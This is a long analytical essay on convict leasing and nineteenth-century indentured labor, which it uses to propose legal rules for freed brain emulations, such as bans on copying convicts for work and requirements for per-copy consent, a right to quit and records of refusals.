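Alabama protected its state prisoners better for a while. Under Reginald Dawson, who became chief inspector in 1885, inspectors reduced workloads and punishments and gave each state prisoner a card with a release date, so that prisoners could complain if a company held them past it. But Dawson's successor dismantled much of his work after 1896, and county prisoners had never had the same protection.

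### Whether leasing replaced slavery

Leased convicts did forced labor under the whip, and some of the first lessees had owned slaves, so many writers have described leasing as a replacement for slavery. Muller objects that leasing involved far fewer people and mostly different work. Enslaved people made up 44 percent of Georgia's population in 1860, while leased convicts made up less than a tenth of a percent in 1880. Most slaves had worked on farms, whereas most convicts worked in mines, brickyards and lumber camps or on railroads.

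To find out who was most at risk of imprisonment, Muller matched the names in the Georgia prison keeper's 1880 report to that year's census and found 1,145 of the 1,185 prisoners. The report gave the county that had convicted each prisoner, which mattered because many were working on the other side of the state. If leasing had replaced slavery, Black men should have been most likely to go to prison in the cotton belt, where slavery had been most common.

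Muller found that a Black man was over 25 percent more likely to be in prison for a property crime in a county at the 90th percentile of population density than in one at the 10th. He was over 50 percent more likely to be there in a county at the 90th percentile of Black landownership than in one at the 10th. Neither factor raised the risk for white men, so a greater supply of things to steal is an unlikely explanation. Neither made much difference to Black men's risk of prison for homicide, a crime that officials found hard to ignore.

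Muller argues that planters had little use for the lease system because it took their workers away, so they often overlooked petty theft or paid a worker's fine to keep him on the farm. In cities and in areas where Black farmers owned land, white residents resented Black independence and had no such reason to avoid prosecuting Black people.

The data are at the county level, so they cannot show whether Black landowners themselves went to prison more often. They also leave out people whose fines were paid by planters who then held them for the debt. Muller thinks this practice, known as peonage, may have served the same purpose in the cotton belt that leasing served elsewhere. The pattern might reverse in a state where landowners used convicts themselves. A Texas sugar planter, for example, could have gained from a conviction.

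Georgia's adoption of leasing also suggests that it did not begin as a plan to restore slavery. A prison warden had proposed leasing the penitentiary in 1853, when nearly all the inmates were white. Union troops burned the building in 1864, just before emancipation brought hundreds of thousands of people under the criminal courts for the first time. New vagrancy and theft laws then filled the prison, which the state could not afford to rebuild. The legislature authorized leasing in December 1866, but the governor preferred to repair the old building. A Union general whom the federal government had put in charge of the state signed the first lease in 1868. In Louisiana, all but one of the 25 Black legislators voted for leasing in 1869.

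Georgia therefore seems to have started leasing because it lacked state capacity, meaning the money and staff to carry out its own policies. This explains why the state leased prisoners out instead of building prisons better than it explains the arrests, which began earlier and helped to control freed people. It also matters less for the later years, because once leasing earned money for the state and for politicians such as Brown, they had good reason to keep it.

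### What convict labor did to free workers

Poyker (2017), in *Economic Consequences of the U.S. Convict Labor System*, studied how prison-made goods affected free workers across the United States from 1850 to 1950. The study covers all prison labor, including leasing. Poyker estimated each county's exposure from the value of the goods prisons made, the prisons' distance from the county, and the number of local people working in the same industries. Wardens might have chosen industries where wages were already changing, so Poyker also based estimates on the size of prisons that states had built before they allowed prison labor.

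Poyker estimates that convict labor slowed the growth of manufacturing wages by 16 percent between 1880 and 1900. Women's wages fell 3.8 times as much as men's, because prisons mostly made clothes and shoes, in industries that employed many women. Firms competing with prisons also looked for better machines and products, which accounts for about 6 percent of the growth in patents in the affected industries. The effects were smaller in the South, but it was the only region where greater exposure to convict labor led to more people in prison, as one would expect if someone was profiting from convictions.

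In the South, competition from convicts also encouraged free workers to organize. Sezer estimates that a 10 percent rise in the share of convict labor led to 9.5 percent more local union assemblies and 16 percent more strikes between 1886 and 1905. As convict labor increased, manufacturing wages grew more slowly in counties without unions, but not measurably more slowly in counties with them. In Tennessee, according to Brinkley, miners' pay fell from $1.25 to $0.50 per ton of coal wherever companies used convicts. TCI admitted that it used convicts mainly to break strikes.

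### Why states stopped leasing

Convict leasing lasted for sixty years, even though newspapers were reporting the abuses within two years of the first leases. Brinkley argues that it ended when convicts stopped being cheap. Political reforms made companies bid openly for them, and the price rose until a convict cost about as much as a free worker. Free miners in Tennessee took up arms against leasing in 1891, and the state gave it up five years later. Georgia ended it in 1908, after an investigation in which legislators worried more about corruption and lost revenue than about cruelty.

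In April 1911 an explosion at Alabama's Banner mine killed 128 men, nearly all of them convicts. Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Banner Mine Tragedy of 1911* describes the explosion as a step toward ending convict leasing, but leasing lasted another seventeen years. The Tennessee Coal, Iron and Railroad Company stopped using convicts in 1912. The state then ran the prison mines itself, sold the coal, and earned more than $1 million that year. In 1924 a prisoner died after being lowered into boiling water, and the investigation that followed helped end both leasing and prison mining in 1928.

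Georgia and other states moved their convicts to public road gangs and state farms. Brinkley thinks this changed who received the money more than it changed the convicts' lives.

### The exception today

The exception is still in the US Constitution. Members of Congress have proposed removing it several times since 2020, without success. Between 2018 and 2024, voters removed similar exceptions from eight state constitutions: Colorado's in 2018, Nebraska's and Utah's in 2020, Alabama's, Oregon's, Tennessee's and Vermont's in 2022, and Nevada's in 2024. Voters rejected such changes in Louisiana in 2022, after the measure's sponsor turned against its wording, and in California in 2024.

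These votes have changed less than their supporters hoped. Tennessee's amendment states that prisoners may still work, and Utah's exempts the lawful administration of criminal justice. In *Lamar v. Williams* (2022), the Colorado Court of Appeals ruled against a prisoner who objected to compulsory work, reasoning that voters had not meant to abolish prison work programs. Other Colorado prisoners sued that year, arguing that threats of isolation and lost privileges amount to force. In 2023 prisoners in Alabama sued over a program that supplies workers to fast-food restaurants and other private businesses.

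### Crimes that only an emulation could commit

A legislature that freed emulations might create new crimes for them, such as copying themselves without a license, leaving a host without permission, or using computing time they had not paid for. An emulation that ran out of money would commit the last crime by continuing to exist. The law should treat an emulation's unpaid hosting bill as a debt, like a human tenant's unpaid rent. Breaking into someone else's server is different, and ordinary criminal law already covers it.

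Leaving a host should not be a crime either, since it amounts to quitting a job and moving house, which free people may do. Unlicensed copying is a harder case, because new copies might need public hosting. But a payment into the hosting fund would deal with that problem without sending anyone to prison. The law should also require proof of who ordered the copy. Otherwise a host could copy an emulation itself and accuse the emulation of ordering it.

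The same host could accuse an emulation of a crime, keep the evidence, and jail and employ the emulation. Georgia's planters protected their workers because the lease system could take a farmhand away for years. A host would lack this motive because it could replace an imprisoned emulated engineer the same day by starting another from the same file. The law should therefore bar a host that brings a charge, and any firm with the same owners, from imprisoning the emulation or using its work.

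Court costs would need a similar rule. If an emulation had to pay for the hardware it runs on during its trial and sentence, the debt could turn thirty days into a year, as court costs did for Cottenham. The public should pay instead, and no court should be able to extend a sentence because of an unpaid bill. Sentences, like transition periods, would need a limit in experienced time, since thirty calendar days at 1,000 times human speed would feel like 82 years.

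### Which copies share the sentence

Suppose an emulated accountant steals from a client on Tuesday. A copy made on Monday has the same character and might have done the same, but it has stolen nothing, so punishing it would mean punishing a disposition. If the accountant had planned the theft by Monday and the copy knowingly helped, a court could convict the copy for its own part.

A copy made on Wednesday is much harder to judge, because it remembers choosing to steal and has as good a claim to be Tuesday's thief as the instance it was copied from. If the law punished only the original instance, a thief could escape by making a copy that went free while the original served the sentence. If it punished every instance in full, ten of them could serve a total of a hundred years for a crime with a ten-year sentence.

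If a thief makes copies of itself after the crime, how to punish each copy may depend on the purpose of the penalty. The copies could split the cost of repaying the victim, who lost the money only once. A ban on handling other people's money could apply to each copy in full, because each might steal again. Confinement as retribution is the hardest case, because dividing the term would reward the thief for making copies, while repeating it would multiply the suffering. A court could reasonably give full terms to copies that the thief made in order to escape, and decide the rest individually. Each copy should have its own trial, because it may have a defense that the others lack.

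Hosts could also tamper with the evidence. An emulation's memory of a crime would prove little if someone had been able to edit its file. A host could replace a convict with a backup made before the crime, and the backup would then serve a sentence for something it had not done and could not remember. Courts would need a copy of the file made at the time of arrest and sealed so that nobody could run it without a judge's permission.

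### Copying a convict for labor

Under the Thirteenth Amendment's wording, a prison might argue that any copy of a convicted emulation is "the party" that the court convicted. One conviction could then supply an unlimited number of forced workers. In Hanson's example, coercion could yield up to $90 a year per worker, so a million copies of one convict would bring in up to $90 million a year, before the costs of control. Leasing stayed small in Georgia partly because the state had to convict each worker separately. Copying would remove that limit, and prosecutors would have the most to gain from convicting whoever had the most valuable skill.

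It could also reduce R, the cost of losing a worker, to almost nothing. A prison that had driven an emulation to collapse could delete it and restore a copy saved the day before within minutes. Official death rates might then be zero, so inspectors would have to count every deletion and restoration. Fining the prison for each one could raise R again, but only if the prison could not hide them.

The law should forbid copying a convicted emulation for work, even with its consent, because a prisoner is in a poor position to refuse. Prisons would need backups in case of hardware failure, but should be able to run one only after the current version has stopped by accident.

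### A flat ban or a narrow exception

A narrow exception could let courts impose work as a punishment but forbid private firms to profit from it. The Forced Labour Convention of 1930 has much the same rule. Supporters could argue that offenders should do something useful for the people they have harmed, and that community service is better than confinement.

Alabama's history is the best argument against relying on such a rule. Convict revenue reached its highest share of the state budget six years after the state took over the prison mines. A government that earns a quarter of its income from prisoners has a strong reason to imprison more people, whether or not a private company shares the profit. To remove that motive, a narrow exception would also have to keep the money from the state, the court and the police, for example by paying all of it to victims.

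A flat ban on forced prison labor would be simpler to enforce, because inspectors would not have to trace where the money went. The common objection that prisoners have to cook and clean does not apply to emulations, which need no meals and have no cells to sweep. Courts could still offer community service as an alternative to confinement, as long as the confinement was no harsher than the crime would otherwise deserve. Imprisoned emulations could also choose to work for the wage a free emulation would get.

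The ban would also make copying less dangerous, since a host could not gain labor by multiplying convicts. But Colorado's experience suggests that removing the exception is not enough if courts can decide that compulsory prison work was never servitude. A statute for emulations should state that no one may make a prisoner work by threatening to slow it down, pause it, delete it, cut it off from its friends or lengthen its sentence.

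## Judging consent given before the work begins: Indian and Chinese indenture

Indentured workers had agreed to their work, at least on paper, unlike the convicts whom judges and sheriffs sent to the mines with or without their consent. More than a million Indians and over 200,000 Chinese went overseas under contract, and a planter accused of keeping slaves could produce the signed document. An emulation's employer could produce one too, perhaps with a recording of the emulation accepting the job. The history of indenture helps show how well such evidence establishes consent.

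### From the recruiter to the plantation

In 1837, as apprenticeship neared its end, the merchant John Gladstone asked the British government for help getting Indian workers. *The Political Economy of Indian Indentured Labor in the Nineteenth Century* (Hui and Kambhampati 2024) reports that he owned nine West Indian plantations and had received £106,769 in compensation for 2,508 slaves. The first Indians reached British Guiana in 1838, some years after planters in Mauritius began importing Indian workers.

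Recruiters earned a fee for each person they delivered to a depot near the port, so they had good reason to lie. A witness told a committee investigating the early traffic to Mauritius that recruits expected to be away for about two months, when they had signed for five years. The committee concluded that recruiters had brought people to Calcutta by "gross misrepresentation and deceit", and that the recruits could not really understand their contracts, even when someone explained them.

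India's government suspended indentured emigration, then reopened it in the 1840s with more safeguards. Under the later rules, a recruit first went before a magistrate, who was supposed to check that the person understood the terms and wanted to go. At the port depot, a doctor examined the recruits, and an official called the Protector of Emigrants supervised their departure. Some recruiters still got around the checks. In 1871 officials uncovered a kidnapping case at Allahabad. As late as 1916, an inquiry by Charles Andrews and William Pearson reported that recruiters were approaching women at pilgrimage sites, offering to take them to their relatives or a shrine, and taking them to the depot instead.

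Emigrants called the contract a *girmit*, from the English word "agreement". Kumar's *Coolies of the Empire* describes a form printed in English and several Indian languages, which set out the work, hours, pay, housing, rations and medical care. The usual term was five years. Workers who wanted to go home then had to pay their own fare, but those who stayed in the colony for another five years could return free. Some earlier emigrants had been promised free passage home as soon as their contracts ended.

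Wages were fixed for the whole term. In Mauritius they began at 8 shillings a month and later rose to 10. The committee on Mauritius put the pay of free workers at 2 to 4 shillings a day. Even at the lowest rate, a free worker could earn 48 shillings in 24 days, six times an indentured worker's starting monthly wage. Food and lodging made up part of the difference. Employers in Mauritius also withheld one rupee in every five toward the fare home. The committee calculated that a worker would lose about 54 rupees this way to insure the employer against a cost of 10, and doubted that employers would refund the money.

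Workers could not choose their plantation or leave it for a better one, but the planter could rent them out. In most colonies, workers who left the estate without a pass risked arrest. Under the "double cut" rule, a worker who missed one day lost two days' pay. Workers could also be jailed for being absent or for failing to finish the work an overseer had set.

Workers could take employers to court, but they usually lost. Hui and Kambhampati cite an official report from the 1870s in which Geoghegan found that planters in British Guiana won 91 percent of the cases they brought, while Indian workers won 38 percent of theirs. Some of that gap might reflect the kinds of cases each side brought, since an absence from work is easier to prove than a beating. But Geoghegan also blamed the courts. Few workers knew the language or the law, and magistrates tended to dismiss testimony from other Indians.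 Breach of contract was a criminal charge, and criminal defendants were not then allowed to testify.

In the first year of Indian indenture in the West Indies, 53 of 405 workers died, or about 131 per 1,000. On Gladstone's estate of Vreed-en-Hoop, eight of 70 died. These death rates are close to those among Alabama's county convicts in the coal mines, though they cover only a few hundred new arrivals, who may have been particularly vulnerable to unfamiliar diseases. *South Asian Indentured Labour* (2021) describes early recruits in Mauritius who went to a police station and asked the officers to arrest them and send them home as criminals.

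### Chinese workers in Cuba

Cuban planters still owned slaves when they began to import Chinese workers in 1847. Most of the Chinese signed for eight years at four pesos a month. A planter who bought a contract from the importer could resell it, so workers signed without knowing whom they would work for.

The Early Americas Digital Archive describes one such contract, which a worker named Chantau signed in 1858 for an even longer term of ten years. His employer owed him salted meat, sweet potatoes, two sets of clothes a year and medical care. Time off for illness did not count toward the ten years, so a man who fell ill from overwork would have to serve longer.

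Many workers could not leave even when their contracts ended. Spanish regulations of 1860 required Chinese workers who arrived in Cuba after early 1861 either to sign another contract when the first ran out or to leave within two months at their own expense. Few could afford the fare on four pesos a month. Those who neither signed nor left risked being held in a government depot and put to work on the roads without pay.

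China and Spain disagreed about how Chinese workers in Cuba were living, and in 1874 China sent a commission to investigate. Chen Lanbin, a Chinese official, led it with two Europeans from China's customs service, A. Macpherson and A. Huber. Over several weeks they visited plantations, jails and depots, took 1,176 depositions from workers, and received 85 petitions with 1,665 signatures. The customs service's press in Shanghai published the Cuba Commission's report, *Chinese emigration*.

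About eight in ten of the witnesses said they had been kidnapped or tricked. The commission found that more than 10 percent of the emigrants had died on the voyage, and that buyers in Havana had treated the sale of contracts as a sale of people. Witnesses described beatings, chains and suicides on the plantations. Many employers refused to give workers the certificate that proved they had completed their term, so those workers had to choose between another contract and the depot.

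The witnesses were not a random sample. Some were in jail, and most had reason to hope that a story of kidnapping would get them home. The Chinese government also wanted evidence against the trade. But hundreds of people on different estates gave similar accounts, and foreign officials who had nothing to gain had described the same abuses. Ng points out in *The Chinese Commission to Cuba (1874)* that, on paper, the workers had gone abroad voluntarily and had wages and legal rights that slaves did not. The commission learned how little these terms meant by asking the workers. In 1877 Spain signed a treaty with China that ended the contract trade.

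### Buying people in order to free them

French recruiters gave workers even less choice about the contract. After France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1848, they bought captives in Africa, declared them free and bound them to work overseas as *engagés* (indentured workers). Officials called such purchases "prior redemptions". Stanziani reports in *Bondage across the Ocean* that France set up centers in Gabon and Senegal in 1853 to buy people for this purpose. Réunion, a French sugar island in the Indian Ocean, received 10,008 Africans as *engagés* in 1858 and 5,027 in 1859.

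A captive who had just been bought could hardly refuse the contract. The buyer could claim to have improved the captive's position, and may have been right if the only alternative was lifelong slavery in Africa. But the purchases also gave slave traders another reason to capture people.

Réunion's employers also extended fixed terms indefinitely. Small planters, who could not easily afford new recruits, withheld workers' wages and identity papers and raised the daily task until few people could complete it. They imposed fines, which became debts that workers had to pay off before leaving. Some people worked eighteen to twenty hours a day under contracts that specified ten. Employers also used force to make workers sign again.

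Each year Réunion's employers sued several hundred workers for breach of contract and usually won. In the 1870s the lower courts convicted one to seven employers a year of violence against workers. One group of Chinese workers refused to let their employer "safeguard" their savings. He claimed the money was his, and a court sentenced them to five to seven years of forced labor.

### How liberals defended the contracts

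Many British politicians who hated slavery accepted indenture, partly because, as Hui and Kambhampati explain, it fit with other freedoms that liberals valued. Lord Glenelg, a government minister, argued that without proof of abuse he had no grounds to stop Indians from moving within the empire. A merchant named Dowson added that no legislature should force people to stay where they faced famine nearly every year. Free traders wanted cheap sugar, and after Parliament voted in 1846 to phase out the tariff advantage for British colonies, colonial planters had to compete with slave-grown sugar from Brazil and Cuba.

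A more practical argument for indenture was the cost of the passage. Someone with no savings could not pay to cross an ocean, and no employer would pay if the worker could leave on arrival. The economist David Galenson uses this reasoning to explain why so many Europeans went to colonial America under indenture. Once Europeans could afford their own passage, most of those who emigrated went without such contracts.

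Lord John Russell, who became colonial secretary in 1839, wanted contracts of no more than one year. Gladstone insisted on five, because he expected a new worker to be of little use for the first six to twelve months. The cost of transport partly supports his position. By one estimate, bringing an Indian worker to the West Indies and back cost about £20. That is 6 shillings and 8 pence a month over five years, but more than 33 shillings a month over one year, when the worker's wage was only about 20 shillings a month.

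But this shows only that someone had to finance the journey. A worker could have repaid the fare from wages at any plantation, or a new employer could have paid off the balance. Prison for missing a day's work protected the money the planter had spent on the fare, but it also let the planter pay less than other employers would have offered.

John Stuart Mill gave the strongest liberal argument against binding contracts. In *On Liberty* (1859) he wrote that people who sell themselves into slavery give up all later use of their freedom, so the law should not enforce the sale. Hui and Kambhampati apply this argument to indenture as well. It applies less clearly to a five-year contract if the worker can choose again when the term ends, but many employers in Cuba and Réunion prevented that.

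The legal historian Robert Steinfeld distinguishes two meanings of "freedom" in labor. Under freedom of contract, workers may make any bargain they like, including one that lets a court jail them for quitting. Employment at will means they can leave whenever they choose without punishment. Nineteenth-century defenders of indenture usually meant freedom of contract, while most people today would expect employment at will.

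Calling the work a contract also made it harder for other governments to intervene. In 1868 a member of Parliament asked the government to press Portugal to stop the shipment of Chinese workers from Macao to Cuba and Peru. The foreign secretary, Lord Stanley, agreed that the abuses were "grave and notorious". He explained that Britain had treaties that let it act against the slave trade, but that it could only give friendly advice where the traffic was legally emigration (quoted in Hui and Kambhampati 2020, *The Political Economy of Indian Indentured Labour in the 19th Century*, an earlier version of their study).

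### Whether the recruits made a real choice

The historian Hugh Tinker took the title of his 1974 book, *A New System of Slavery*, from the abolitionists' attacks on indenture. He stressed kidnapping and fraud, deaths at sea, and the lack of family life on plantations. In his view, indenture differed from slavery only in that it was temporary.

Other historians think this leaves out what the migrants wanted. In the 1960s, K. L. Gillion found that most Indians in Fiji ended up better off than relatives who stayed in their villages. Brij Lal, whose grandfather had gone to Fiji under indenture, studied the records of 45,439 people who left northern India for the colony. They came from a wide range of castes and from a population that already traveled for work. Lal argued that indenture was an improvement for many of them, particularly those at the bottom of village society. Piet Emmer argues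 that indenture had more in common with free European emigration than with the slave trade.

Lal also thought that recruiters would have struggled to deceive people on a large scale, because officials canceled many of their licenses and doctors rejected many recruits. This is weak evidence. Officials may have canceled licenses because fraud was common, and a doctor could find recruits fit to cut cane without checking whether they knew where they were going. Lal's later work on Fiji describes brutal overseers, loneliness and high rates of suicide.

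Persaud (2019), in *Escaping Local Risk by Entering Indentureship*, used about 250,000 individual records to trace migration from the districts of India to four major destinations between 1873 and 1916. More people left districts where prices were volatile. Persaud thinks the fixed wage attracted them. Someone whose farm brought in 20 in a good year and nothing in a bad one might reasonably prefer a guaranteed 8, even though the farm averaged 10.

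Persaud (2017) reports in *New Researcher Prize* that castes that owned and invested in land responded more strongly to volatility than those that lived at subsistence. People from volatile districts were also less likely to go home. These patterns would be surprising if recruiters had kidnapped whomever they could find. They are less useful for judging fraud, because people desperate to leave would also be easier to mislead. Persaud describes the contract as "temporary slavery" and asks why someone would choose it.

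Some of the people with the most reason to emigrate could not leave. Aggarwal found in *Famine, Institutions, and Indentured Migration in Colonial India* that famines increased indentured emigration between 1860 and 1912, but by less in areas where landlords collected the land tax. Landlords there rarely reduced what tenants owed after a bad harvest, and the resulting debts kept people at home in a kind of bondage that indenture might have let them escape.

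Workers' choices after their first contract are better evidence of consent than their first signature. Some Indians went home and then signed up again, sometimes for a different colony. They knew what plantation work was like and had a real chance to refuse it, so their second contract was probably an informed choice. Munshi Rahman Khan, whose verses Kumar quotes, finished his five years in Suriname and then worked there as a foreman for another twenty. A second contract signed in Cuba under the 1860 rules, however, is very weak evidence of consent.

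Return rates are harder to interpret. Only about a third of Réunion's indentured immigrants went home in the 1850s and 1860s. Of those who stayed, some had settled happily, some could not afford the fare, and some had employers who would not release them. Women were generally less likely than men to return to India, which Hui and Kambhampati attribute partly to the stigma that widows and runaways faced at home. A woman could therefore have good reason to stay even in a colony where overseers abused women.

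Tinker and his critics can both be right about different people. Indenture drew in kidnapped pilgrims, misinformed farmers and experienced migrants, all under much the same contract. They also faced the same penalties, so workers who discovered they had been deceived could not leave.

### An original who signs for its copies

An emulation could understand its contract far better than most indentured workers did, since it could read the terms and talk to others who had done the job. But whoever signs the contract might not do the work. For example, an original could accept a fee to let a firm run a thousand copies for a year, and keep the fee while the copies did the work.

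Each copy would remember agreeing to the work, but this does not settle whether the agreement binds it, even though a person who signed a contract yesterday is usually bound by it today. The original signed knowing that it would also go on with its own life and could spend the money, while a copy would have to do the work without getting the money. In this respect the original is more like a recruiter, who earns a fee for sending other people to work.

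A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading-group guide to part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, argued that it would be easy to find people who would let themselves be copied with no assurances about how the copies would live. Such people would only have to be selfish and think of the copies as someone else. Another commenter suggested that the law treat everyone copied from one person as a single unit, free to govern itself even as a dictatorship, reasoning that copies ruled by their original would have done the same in its place. A third objected that a unit allowed to delete its members could also threaten and abuse them.

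The objection is sound, because a person who would exploit others in some circumstances has not thereby agreed to be exploited. An original should be able to authorize copies of themselves, but not to bind those copies to work.

The first people to be emulated would have a stronger reason to be careful. In the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson points out that the first scans would destroy the brain. People would volunteer only if they expected decent treatment, because they would have no other life to return to, and scanning anyone else would mean killing them against their will. This makes slavery by general agreement less likely at the start. It would not protect later copies if conditions got worse, just as an honest first employer did not protect a Chinese worker whose contract had been sold.

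### Trying again until someone agrees

A recruiter in India had to find someone new after each refusal, but an emulation's employer could ask the same person again, and that person wouldn't remember the first conversation. The employer could change the wording, the time of day or the emulation's mood, and keep the copy that finally accepted.

If the chance that any one copy agrees is p, and the employer tries n copies, the chance that at least one agrees is

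1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an employer asks copies of the same emulation for consent until one agrees. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts give the employer a 63 percent chance of getting a yes, and 300 give a 95 percent chance. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, so identical copies would have to face somewhat different conditions each time. Once a copy agreed, the employer could make a million workers from it. Each would remember saying yes, and none would know about the refusals.

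The employer could also restart a copy from the moment of consent. Suppose an emulation accepts a job on Monday morning and wants to quit by Friday. The employer lets it quit, then starts a copy saved on Monday. The new worker has just agreed and is looking forward to the job. By doing this 260 times, the employer could get five years of labor from a mind that decided to quit every week.

Indentured workers could learn from experience. A migrant who came home could warn the village, and one who had served five years could refuse to sign again. If an emulation is restarted from a copy saved just after it agreed to work, it loses what it learned on the job but is still bound by the agreement. Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery then becomes more relevant, because repeated restarts could give a one-week contract the effect of a contract for life.

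### Workers who would never refuse

Employers might not need such tricks if they could find workers who wanted to agree to the work. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggests that investors would find it most profitable to create "voluntary slaves", who would willingly work for no more than it cost to run them. The investors could copy the most compliant workers and perhaps modify them. Some of these workers might want to give any extra income back to their employer, so paying them more would change nothing, even though they had full legal rights. Caplan likewise expects employers to choose docile people to copy.

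Hanson replied in the reading group that selecting workers for such generosity seemed fanciful, since people earning subsistence wages would have almost nothing to give away. He thought the relevant question was whether people would copy themselves knowing the copies would earn little. If many would, employers would hardly need to select for that willingness.

Hanson also rejected the comparison with slavery, because most people in history have been poor without being slaves. A poor emulation might work long hours, but it need not feel hunger, cold or illness, and its surroundings could look luxurious at almost no cost. Another commenter asked what the difference was if poor people also had to do work they hated to survive. Hanson answered that most poor people in history did not work for an employer.

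Hanson is right that low pay alone does not make someone a slave. A person who enjoys a job, knows what else is available and can leave at any time is free even if the job pays almost nothing. But his answer about history is less reassuring for emulations than for peasants. A poor peasant with a plot of land could live without an employer, while an emulation without savings or guaranteed hosting would need one to keep running.

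Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes workers who would accept their own deletion. A group of related emulations would save a file of one member when it was rested and at its best. For each short task, the group would start a copy from that file and delete it when the task was done. No one would work while tired, so Shulman thinks output could rise severalfold. Members would accept deletion because they cared more about the group's goals than their own survival, or because they thought they would live on in the other copies.

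Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers leaned toward the view that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person would die. He notes that the survey had no question about being deleted while a sibling copy carried on, so it is only indirect evidence that people would accept this.

Some members of such a group could consent as genuinely as a soldier who volunteers for a dangerous mission. But Shulman also expects groups to test copies for loyalty, use psychological methods to strengthen their willingness to die, and delete them before their values could change. It would be hard to tell a freely held belief from one the group had produced. Competition would also make refusal harder. If wages fell to the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let these groups outbid emulations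 that wanted to stay alive. Eventually nearly every worker might consent to deletion, because those who refused could no longer afford to run.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without it. They add that consent is an unreliable safeguard if someone has engineered it, or if one unusually compliant individual can copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". They also argue against making minds that would probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to exist.

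This last proposal matters because no test of consent could protect a worker designed never to object. Selecting people who like a job is usually harmless, and employers do it now. Editing a mind so that bad treatment cannot bother it is different, because the employer changes the worker to avoid improving the job. A law could allow selection but ban this kind of editing. It would also need to set minimum conditions, such as rest and contact with others, that no worker could sign away.

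### Which rules would keep consent meaningful

Three rules follow fairly directly from the history of indenture. Every copy must agree for itself, any copy may end its contract, and no one may punish a breach as a crime. The table shows how these rules would work against the methods described above.

| What the employer does | Each copy must agree | Any copy may quit | No criminal penalty | What else the law would need |
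|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the original to sign for its copies | Prevents it | Frees copies that agreed and regret it | Makes quitting safer | Hosting for copies that refuse |
| Tries many copies and keeps the one that agrees | Does not prevent it | Helps if that copy changes its mind | Makes quitting safer | A record of every refusal |
| Restarts a copy from the moment it agreed | Does not prevent it, since the copy has just agreed | Helps each copy only until the next restart | No effect on restarting | Notice of what earlier copies decided |
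| Edits a copy so that it never objects | Does not prevent it | No help, since the copy will not want to quit | No help | A ban on such editing, and minimum conditions |

Asking each copy for its consent would take little time. A copy made for a day's work could spend its first few minutes reading the terms and talking to someone independent of the employer. It would have to know that it would not be deleted for refusing. Otherwise, its agreement would mean no more than that of a captive the French had just bought. Whoever ordered the copy could pay for its hosting if it refused, so firms would lose money by copying people likely to refuse.

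That payment would also make repeated attempts expensive, but only if the employer could not hide them. The tamper-resistant logs that inspectors would use to check working time could also record each offer to a copy and the copy's answer. An employer that had asked 300 copies before one agreed would have to disclose this to that copy and to a regulator. The regulator could ban further attempts after a few refusals unless the employer improved the offer.

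Restarting a file after a copy has quit needs a different rule. The employer could be required to tell each new copy how many earlier ones had done the work, how many had quit and why. This would be better than a complete ban on reusing the file, which would let one unhappy copy decide for all the others, some of whom might like the job. Earlier copies should also be able to leave messages that the employer could not edit, which would serve the same purpose as the accounts of migrants who came home and described the plantation. If 80 of 100 copies quit within a week, the regulator would have good reason to doubt that they had understood what they were agreeing to.

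Employers would probably object to the right to quit, as Gladstone did, on the grounds that they had to recover what they had spent. A firm might pay heavily to train an emulation and lose it the next day. But the firm could then ask the original for permission to start another copy from the same training, and offer the new copy the job, so it would lose much less than a planter who had paid for a worker's ocean passage. The firm could also offer a bonus for finishing a project, provided it did not withhold wages already earned, which planters in Mauritius did.

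Some jobs need a firm commitment. An emulated surgeon should not be able to walk out mid-operation, and the law could require a safe handover or a short notice period, measured in the emulation's own time. If a worker broke a reasonable commitment, the employer could sue for its actual losses, much as the U.S. Supreme Court allowed for debtors in *Clyatt*. The damages would need a cap, or they could bind an emulation as tightly as fines bound workers on Réunion.

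The right to quit is the most important of the three rules, because it protects workers whose first agreement was a mistake. An Indian farmer who believed he was going away for two months could have gone home when he learned the truth, if the law had let him leave and someone had paid his fare. An emulation that quit would need guaranteed hosting instead of a fare.

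## Preventing replacement by less protected workers

Even with guaranteed hosting, no debts and the right to quit, a freed emulation could lose its job to a worker with none of these protections. West Indian planters started looking for such workers early in the apprenticeship period, before anyone on their estates was free to bargain.

On 4 January 1836 John Gladstone wrote to Gillanders, Arbuthnot & Co., a trading firm in Calcutta. As Scoble reports in *Indian Indentured Immigration to Guyana*, Gladstone expected apprenticeship to end in 1840 and doubted that freed people would stay on the plantations afterward. He wanted laborers from a similar climate.

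### The first ships, the ban and the return of recruiting

In January 1838 two ships left Calcutta for British Guiana with 169 and 259 people aboard, according to an official *Memorandum on the Hill Coolie Papers* of 1839. ("Coolie" was a term for Asian laborers and is now an insult.) The ships arrived in May, three months before the colony's freed people could leave the estates. An article on the website The British Empire gives the number who landed as 396, while The National Archives' *A new system of slavery* gives 419.

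On the Belle Vue estate, 20 of the newcomers died of disease and 29 more had severe ulcers. Some ran away, believing they could walk back to Calcutta. After reports of floggings at Gladstone's own estate, a Colonial Office representative recommended dismissing the manager and overseers, but they kept their jobs. India's government banned the traffic in 1839. In February 1840 Lord John Russell, the colonial secretary, refused to reopen it to British Guiana because he feared "a new system of slavery".

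While the ban lasted, planters in British Guiana turned to other West Indian colonies for workers, forming a society in 1839 to bring them in. Guyanese Online's *West Indian and African Migration to British Guiana from 1834* (2020) describes how planters lured one another's recruits away with higher wages. The departures also pushed up wages on the islands the migrants had left. A planter who paid for a free migrant's passage could therefore lose both the worker and the money, which made indenture more attractive.

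Planters lobbied against the ban until it ended for Mauritius in 1842 and for British Guiana, Trinidad and Jamaica in 1844. Recruiters then sent Indian workers to the West Indies until 1917, except for a pause between 1848 and 1851.

### Africans taken off slave ships

The Royal Navy gave the planters another supply of workers. Domingues da Silva, Eltis and colleagues (2014) count 180,969 Africans whom Britain and other governments freed from the slave trade in *The Diaspora of Africans Liberated from Slave Ships in the Nineteenth Century*. British law did not treat them as slaves, but the 1807 act against the slave trade let officials put them in the armed forces or bind them as apprentices for up to fourteen years. Under the act, these contracts were as binding as if the person had volunteered.

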